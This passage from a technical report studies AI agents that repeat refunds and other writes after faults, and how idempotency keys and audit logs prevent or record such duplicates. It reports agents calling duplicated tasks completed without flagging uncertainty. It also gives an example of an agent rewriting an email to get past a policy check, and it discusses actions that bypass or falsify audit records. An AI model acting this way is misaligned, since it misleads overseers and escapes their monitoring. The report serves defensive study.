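2. In the late world, the first refund becomes visible at t₀ + δ + λ, which is after tᵣ.
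3. Until tᵣ, every lookup gives the same answer in both worlds. The policy can't distinguish them, so it sends the second request in the late world too.
4. The original request also executes, at t₀ + δ, and the customer gets two refunds.

For example, suppose the policy is to look for the refund for five minutes before retrying, and lookups lag by two minutes. If the original request is stuck for eight minutes, the retry and the original both go through, and the customer is paid twice. A smarter model can't avoid this, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet when it retries.

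The agent can leave the refund unresolved and ask a person, but it can then no longer guarantee finishing within T. Alternatively, if the processor guarantees that no request stays in progress longer than Δ, the agent can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few APIs document such a limit.

### Why a key is enough

The second proposition assumes that the service carries out the request for each key at most once, answers repeated requests with the original outcome, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. Under the policy, the sender repeats the request with the same key until the service acknowledges it.

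Every copy of the request, including a delayed original, has the same key, so at most one takes effect. The sender keeps sending the request until it receives an acknowledgement, so at least one takes effect. The action is therefore carried out exactly once, whether the first attempt failed, succeeded, arrived late, stopped halfway or arrived twice.

Real services only partly meet the assumptions. A service can break the "at most once" guarantee by deleting the key before a late copy of the request arrives, and the "at least once" guarantee by returning a saved error on every retry, as version 1 of Stripe's API can.

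### What agents did when few writes accepted keys

LIMBO's main experiment ran all nine models in the minimal harness. Only charges, and posts on one social platform, accepted keys. The table gives the share of episodes with a duplicate and leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only 87% of its planned runs.

| Fault | Reply to the agent | What happened | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
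| Lost acknowledgement | timeout | the write took effect | 0.5% | 18% |
| Misleading error | status 500 | the write took effect | 8% | 47% |
| Late commit | timeout | the write took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| Redelivery | success | the write took effect twice | 74% | 75% |

After a lost acknowledgement, frontier models usually checked, found that the action had taken effect, and did not resend the request. When the commit was late, they checked and found nothing, and often sent the request again. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplication rate, at 25% of late commits, while the other five frontier models ranged from 46% to 72%.

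All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before repeating a late write still produced a duplicate. Nearly all were using lookups with a known lag, and they counted that lag from the error, although the write happened later. For example, if a request to send an email times out at second 0, the email goes out at second 90, and the Sent folder lags by 120 seconds, the email won't appear in the folder until second 210. An agent that checks at second 120 sees only emails sent before second 0.

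The agent has no reason to check whether its request was delivered again, because the first reply reports success. Only a key sent with the original request can prevent the duplicate, which is why strong and weak models did equally badly.

Li also estimated each factor's share of the explained variation in duplicates. When an immediate check could reveal the outcome, the model accounted for 53% and the service's contract (its support for keys and lookups) for 30%. When it couldn't, the contract accounted for 81% and the model for 8%. Li calculated these shares after the planned analysis, so they are exploratory, but they agree with the first proposition.

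The results may understate how often the models duplicate actions, because every instruction asked for each action to happen exactly once. In a separate comparison of six models, removing that request raised the duplicate rate from 58% to 71% for late commits, and from 12% to 22% for faults that a check could resolve.

The agents' final reports didn't reveal the problem. In 90% of the main experiment's 1,279 episodes with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed. In 80%, it also listed no action as uncertain, so an employee who relied on the report would have had no reason to open the log.

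### Keys compared with waiting

A second experiment used four of the models and changed only the services, so that every write that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Among episodes with a fault, the share with duplicates fell from 28% to 4% overall, from 61% to 9% for late commits, and from 74% to 7% for redelivery. The agents attached keys in 98% of these episodes without a reminder.

Li also tested a "guard", a harness component that attaches keys automatically, checks before an identical retry and blocks repeats that it can't verify. With keys on every write, the guard raised exactly-once success to 99%. Without them, it helped frontier models little, and GPT-6 Sol's duplicates on late commits rose from 50% to 71%. After the guard sent a notice that it would check before any retry, the model asked the human operator less often.

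Automatic retries in a layer below the model did more damage. A client that silently retried requests after timeouts and server errors cut exactly-once success from 72% to 50%, because it duplicated writes before the model could check anything.

A third experiment tested waiting, again with four models. Late requests were delayed by 40 seconds to two hours, with a long tail of slow requests.

| Method | Exactly-once success | Average simulated time per episode |
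|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Harness waits five minutes, then checks | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Harness waits an hour, then checks | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Keys on every write, with the guard | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Even an hour's wait was too short in 18% of the simulated cases. But waiting can work better if the delay is short and predictable. When every late request took exactly 90 seconds, a two-minute wait reached 99%, compared with 93% for keys with the guard. A shop can use this method if its processor documents a short maximum delay.

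The choice of harness made little difference. Duplicate rates with the ordinary services were between 26% and 30% in all four harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model tested in all four, produced no duplicates in any of them when every write had a key.

### Keeping the key the same

The service has to honour the key, and the caller has to send the same key on every attempt. Li examined late writes that agents repeated when keys were available. In 432 cases the agent reused the original key, and none led to a duplicate. In another 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these led to duplicates. In two cases the agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1", and both led to duplicates. Li recommends that the harness assign one key to each intended action and replace any different key the model supplies on a retry.

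Other experiments give more reason to take this job away from the model. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models the original key, stated that the service would honour it, and added an unrelated key to the prompt. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the original key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the unrelated one an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". In the other 30 decisions, it retried with the unrelated key 11 times and left the matter unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra were right every time.

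Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, studied agents that write code containing several API calls. When the code fails partway, the agent rewrites it and runs it again, often repeating writes that had already succeeded. These failures arose without injected faults. Among 143 such cases with a clear outcome, 30 recoveries did harm, and 20 of those duplicated something. In a pilot of 17 episodes, the harness required the model to supply an identifier for each write. This didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model generated new identifiers for the same operation.

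Li's agents reused keys much more reliably, probably because they were repeating a single call that was still in the conversation, whereas the pilot's model was rewriting a whole program. The pilot also used gpt-oss-20b, a small model much less capable than current frontier models. But in *Rubicon*, a study of crash recovery cited by Trofimov and Novikov, agents regenerated the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

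The harness could instead compute the key from the content of the call, so that identical calls get identical keys. Trofimov and Novikov estimated that this would have caught every harmful write in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries. But in 30 episodes it would also have matched writes that the task needed. For example, an agent that empties a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues include a time period in the computed key, which lets the same action happen again later. With hour-long periods, a harness that computed a request's key at 10:59, crashed, and recomputed it at 11:01 would get a different key.

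The shop's harness should therefore store the key with its intention record and reuse it whenever the harness itself repeats call-5. If the outcome of call-5 is unknown and the model makes a new call, call-6, with the same arguments, the harness can't distinguish a retry from a second credit by the arguments alone. It should hold call-6 until it has determined the outcome of call-5.

### Receivers that accept no key

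LIMBO's services are simulated, its tasks are fairly short, and its human operator always answers truthfully when available, so the benefit from keys could differ with real services. A bigger obstacle is that a team can't add keys to someone else's API. In LIMBO's ordinary setting, two of the eleven writes that are unsafe to repeat accept a key, and Li suspects that the share is lower in many real APIs.

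*The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026) proposes a common header, but the October 2026 text is still a draft. Many of the adopters it lists are payment companies. According to the draft, a client can't assume that a server will respect the key unless the client knows this in advance. A server that ignores the header may still reply normally, so the shop should test each service by sending a harmless request twice.

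Two interfaces to the same service can also differ in whether they require an idempotency key. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) examines a checkout protocol whose ordinary web interface requires a key for changes. Its Model Context Protocol version has a field for the key but doesn't require it, so a request without one is valid. In the paper's formal model, replaying such a request can repeat both the payment and the order.

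A key also doesn't prevent duplicates when the retry goes to a different receiver. If the refund request times out and the shop switches to a backup processor, the backup has no record of the first attempt. *Keep the Process, Change the Supplier* (2026) proposes a runtime that stops switching suppliers once an outcome is uncertain and records which supplier to ask about it.

Even where keys prevent duplicates, the log can still be incomplete. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, injected crashes into an agent runtime that combined keys with a durable log of actions. It repeated no effects in 200 crash and replay tests, while each of three simpler designs repeated 117. Xu then removed the log's entries for starting and finishing an action but kept the receiver's protection against duplicates. No effects were repeated, but all 170 effects in that test lacked a final entry. Another version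 kept the log but stopped querying the receiver for the outcome after a crash. It also produced no duplicates, but all 100 crashes that came after an effect stayed unresolved. The shop therefore needs to store the processor's answer after a safe retry, as well as the key.

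## Which changes the log captures, and in what detail

Outbox rows and idempotency keys cover only actions taken through tools built to use them. Suppose a fault on the shop's website has created duplicate orders. The agent cancels one, order 4417, with cancel_order. It then writes a script to clean up the rest and runs it with a general-purpose tool, run_script. The script connects to the database and cancels 12 more orders in a single SQL statement. The next day, the shop discovers that five of the 12 were genuine.

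To fix this, someone has to find out which orders the script changed, what they contained before, and that the agent was responsible. How much of this they can find out depends on where the shop records changes.

| Place | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's own transaction | the cancellation of order 4417, its old and new status, and the agent's identifiers | the 12 orders that the script cancelled |
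| The harness | both tool calls, their arguments and the customer's messages | which 12 orders the script matched, and their previous contents |
| The database's log, read by CDC | all 13 changed rows | which agent made the changes and why, and anything outside the database |

### The tool, the harness and the database log

The tool's transaction produces the best entry because cancel_order has both the order's row and the harness's identifiers. But an agent that can write code can make changes that no tool's author planned for, which have no outbox insert.

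The harness also covers run_script and can store the script's full text. But a script such as "cancel every order that has the same customer, product and date as another" doesn't list the orders it cancels. Running the same search the next day may return a different list because the orders have changed. The hidden configuration change in Cordon's tests is similar because the request to run a helper command didn't mention the file it would alter.

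CDC captures every committed row change, whichever program made it, but a cancellation by an employee looks the same as one by the agent. Reads, rolled-back attempts, refunds and emails don't appear. By default, PostgreSQL passes on the new row without the old values of ordinary columns, so the shop has to set the table's replica identity to FULL to get them.

Logging systems for agents have a similar trade-off between context and coverage. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that most logging tools sit inside the agent's software, where they have its context. A smaller group records activity from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system, which covers more but makes it harder to match an action to an agent. Only a few tools do both.

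The shop can combine the outbox, CDC and triggers for its database. A tool that uses the outbox writes the order's row and the event in one transaction, so CDC can deliver them together. For scripts, the harness can use a database account reserved for agents, and a trigger can copy the account's name into an audit row. The harness could also set the tool call's identifier on the connection for the trigger to copy, although the script could overwrite that identifier.

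### An audit logger is another dual write

A simpler idea is to wrap every tool in a separate audit logger. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) calls this reusable pattern Action Audit Trail. The wrapper writes an entry to an audit store before the tool runs and another when the tool finishes or fails. The tools don't have to change.

The audit store and the shop's database don't share a transaction, so a crash can leave a missing event, a phantom event or an open entry like an unfinished intention record, depending on when the logger writes. Yu's sample code also doesn't check whether the store accepted the entry, so a tool may run unrecorded while the store is down.

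For database changes, the tool's own transaction should include the audit row. A rollback then removes that row too, so the harness's log needs to record attempts and refusals. These can matter as much as the final action. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of only the sent email doesn't show whether the agent was working around the policy.

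### Changes that bypass the recorder

All these designs assume that every effect passes through the path where it is recorded. Chen and colleagues make this assumption an explicit rule, called boundary completeness, in Cordon. Before a task commits, every operation with side effects must be in the task's record, either as an ordinary entry or as a boundary violation. Cordon rejects tools that can't declare what they will affect, or records their calls as violations. But nobody can check the rule from the record alone, because an operation that Cordon never intercepted leaves no entry.

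Cordon's shadow copy reduces this risk for commands because Cordon records the files a command actually changed and blocks network access by default. This works for local files but not for a remote service whose changes Cordon can't observe.

According to Mohammadi and colleagues, Atomix relies on every call with an effect going through an adapter, on the adapters describing those calls correctly, and on the orchestrator advancing the frontiers only when earlier work has finished. In their tests, 66 of 200 trials broke a consistency rule when adapters named too few of the resources a call affected. No trials did when adapters named too many, though that can make unrelated work wait. For an audit record, naming too many resources is also safer than naming too few. If an adapter lists the order but not the stock level that the tool also changes, an investigator won't know to check the stock.

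Even when an action has a log entry, the entry may not match what the action did, because the log is only as reliable as the component that runs the actions. Balakrishnan and colleagues warn that an approved action could alter that component so that it reports false results from then on.

The shop can make bypassing harder by withholding the database password from run_script, so that scripts can change orders only through recorded tools. This also makes the agent less capable, and Balakrishnan and colleagues make the same objection to tight sandboxes.

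The shop can also check afterwards for changes that bypassed the outbox. A small program can read the CDC stream, group the changes by transaction, and report any transaction that changed an order without inserting an outbox row. It would have reported the clean-up script as one transaction with 12 changed orders and no event, and the shop could then have started restoring orders within minutes instead of the next day. To find refunds that bypassed the outbox, the shop can compare the outbox with the card processor's list of refunds.

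### Measuring coverage and detail

Nian and colleagues' action coverage rate, the share of relevant actions that appear in the record, makes these comparisons more precise. An action counts as covered if at least one of its fields is recorded. Record fidelity measures how detailed the entries are. It is the share of required fields recorded for each covered action, averaged over all covered actions.

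We assume that the 13 cancellations are the relevant actions and that each needs five fields: the agent, the tool call, the time, the order number and the previous status. We count the harness's single entry for the script as covering all 12 of the script's orders, and CDC includes the old values.

| Record | Orders covered | Coverage rate | Required fields present | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
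| Outbox | 1 of 13 | 8% | all five | 100% |
| Harness log | 13 of 13 | 100% | four for order 4417, three for each of the others | 62% |
| CDC | 13 of 13 | 100% | three for each order | 60% |

The harness's fidelity is (4/5 + 12 × 3/5) ÷ 13, or about 62%. CDC has nearly the same score but lacks different fields. An engineer could restore the five genuine orders from CDC alone, but wouldn't know who had cancelled them. The harness log shows that the agent was responsible, but not which orders to restore. Together, the two records have all five fields for every order if something links the script's tool call to its transaction.

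The coverage rate corresponds to the first test for every remedy, which is whether each change has an entry. It doesn't cover the second test, because a phantom event leaves the score unchanged. It also gives a missing refund of 6,000 the same weight as a missing refund of 6. The total number of actions has to come from outside the log, because a shop that counts only the actions in its log will always score 100%.

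Nian and colleagues don't report either measure for a real system. They offer less direct evidence from a scan of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings. Of these, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The findings are weaknesses in the code, so they are little help in estimating how many actions would be missing from the projects' logs.

A second test, which is more useful to the shop, used a layer that checked each tool call before it ran and kept a signed record of it. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. Each record contained the tool's name, arguments and output, the time, and the policy decision, but not the full chain of people and agents behind the request. The team built the tools used in both tests and gives no guidance on what score is good enough.

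### Agent Flight Recorder's eight fields

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a fuller record, with eight fields for each action. The table applies these fields to order 4417 and adds where the shop would get each one.

| Field | Content for order 4417 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | the model's request to run cancel_order on order 4417 | harness |
| Policy evaluation | the rules checked, their version and the result | harness |
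| Human approval | who approved the action, when, and what they were shown | harness |
| Execution | the exact command and its parameters | tool |
| Effects | the result and what changed | tool or CDC |
| Context provenance | the documents and earlier results used, and whether this was the live system | harness |
| Code provenance | the versions of the agent and its tools | deployment records |
| Delegation provenance | which agent asked for the action, and with what authority | harness |

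Separate fields make the log easier to search. In a simulated incident, a text search of plain logs for the relevant policy check returned 79 entries, only one of which was correct. A search by field returned only the correct entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues wrote both the incidents and the queries, and they accept that part of the improvement comes from the search method. The full recorder took a median of 48 microseconds per event and used 512 bytes, compared with 272 bytes for plain logging.

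They leave out the model's reasoning because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and providers may forbid storing it. But Yu wants the record to explain why the agent acted and to include its chain of reasoning. For the shop, the customer's message and the documents the agent read are better evidence than the agent's own account, which can be wrong. For example, agents reported many duplicated tasks as completed.

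The recorder also makes tampering visible. Each entry contains a hash, a short value computed from the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. But Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal. The chain can't reveal an action that never reached the recorder. The shop would still need intention records, because an entry that includes an action's effects can't be finished until the tool has returned.

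### A row that can reverse the cancellation

The fields to store depend on the questions someone may later ask. For example, if the shop requires a manager's approval for large cancellations, an outbox without an approval column won't show whether the agent complied, however many events it records.

The outbox row for cancel_order already identifies the order, the event, the agent, the task and the tool call. To support a reversal, it needs a fuller payload and some more columns:

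| Column | Value for order 4417 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| payload | old and new values of every changed column | restores the order |
| requested_by | customer-902 | identifies the person or agent who asked |
| policy_result | allowed, cancellation rules v12 | shows which rules applied |
| approved_by | "not required", or an employee's identifier | shows who authorised the change |
| agent_version, tool_version | the versions running at the time | helps find other changes made by the same faulty code |
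| created_at | the database's time | places the change in time |
| reverses | empty | holds the id of an earlier event if this one undoes it |

The approval column contains "not required" because an empty value could also mean that the tool had failed to record the approval. Longer material, such as the customer's messages and the documents the agent used, can stay in the harness's log under the identifier call-5.

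Suppose that cancelling an order also clears its delivery date. Restoring the status alone would then leave a paid order that nobody is due to deliver. The tool should read the old values in the statement that changes them, so that no other program can alter the row in between. PostgreSQL 18 and later can do this with old and new in the RETURNING clause:

```sql
WITH changed AS (
  UPDATE orders
     SET status = 'cancelled',
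         delivery_date = NULL,
         row_version = row_version + 1
   WHERE id = 4417 AND status = 'paid'
  RETURNING
    jsonb_build_object('status', old.status,
      'delivery_date', old.delivery_date,
      'row_version', old.row_version) AS old_values,
    jsonb_build_object('status', new.status,
      'delivery_date', new.delivery_date,
      'row_version', new.row_version) AS new_values
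)
INSERT INTO outbox
  (id, aggregatetype, aggregateid, type, payload,
   agent_id, task_id, tool_call_id, requested_by,
   policy_result, approved_by, agent_version, tool_version)
SELECT gen_random_uuid(), 'order', '4417', 'OrderCancelled',
       jsonb_build_object('old', old_values, 'new', new_values),
       'support-agent-2', 'task-881', 'call-5', 'customer-902',
       'allowed, cancellation rules v12', 'not required',
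       'agent-3.1', 'cancel-order-2.4'
  FROM changed;
```

The database fills in created_at by default. Unlike the two separate statements used earlier, this one inserts no event if the order is no longer "paid". The tool should still check that the statement inserted one row, and tell the model if it didn't.

Suppose the old row_version was 7 and the new one is 8. An engineer can then reverse the cancellation with the stored values:

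```sql
UPDATE orders
   SET status = 'paid',
       delivery_date = '2026-12-11',
       row_version = row_version + 1
 WHERE id = 4417 AND row_version = 8;
```

The condition on row_version protects later changes. If an employee has edited the order since the cancellation, the update matches no row and a person has to decide what to keep. The same transaction should insert an OrderReinstated event, with the cancellation's id in its reverses column.

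Keeping old values means keeping personal data, such as a customer's former address. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with privacy law, but they don't work out a solution. Storing only the columns that changed reduces the amount of personal data in the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt the details separately and keep only their hash in the log, so an operator can disclose one event without the rest.

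The shop may also want a hash chain, because an administrator can still alter an ordinary table. If each transaction had to include the previous row's hash, every cancellation would have to wait for the one before it. The relay can instead build the chain when it copies events to an archive, but that chain can't show whether someone altered a row before it was copied.

Before running the reversal, the engineer should search the outbox for call-5, which also appears on the RefundRequested row. If the customer has already received the 60, setting the order back to "paid" would make the shop's records wrong. The shop would first have to ask the customer to pay again.
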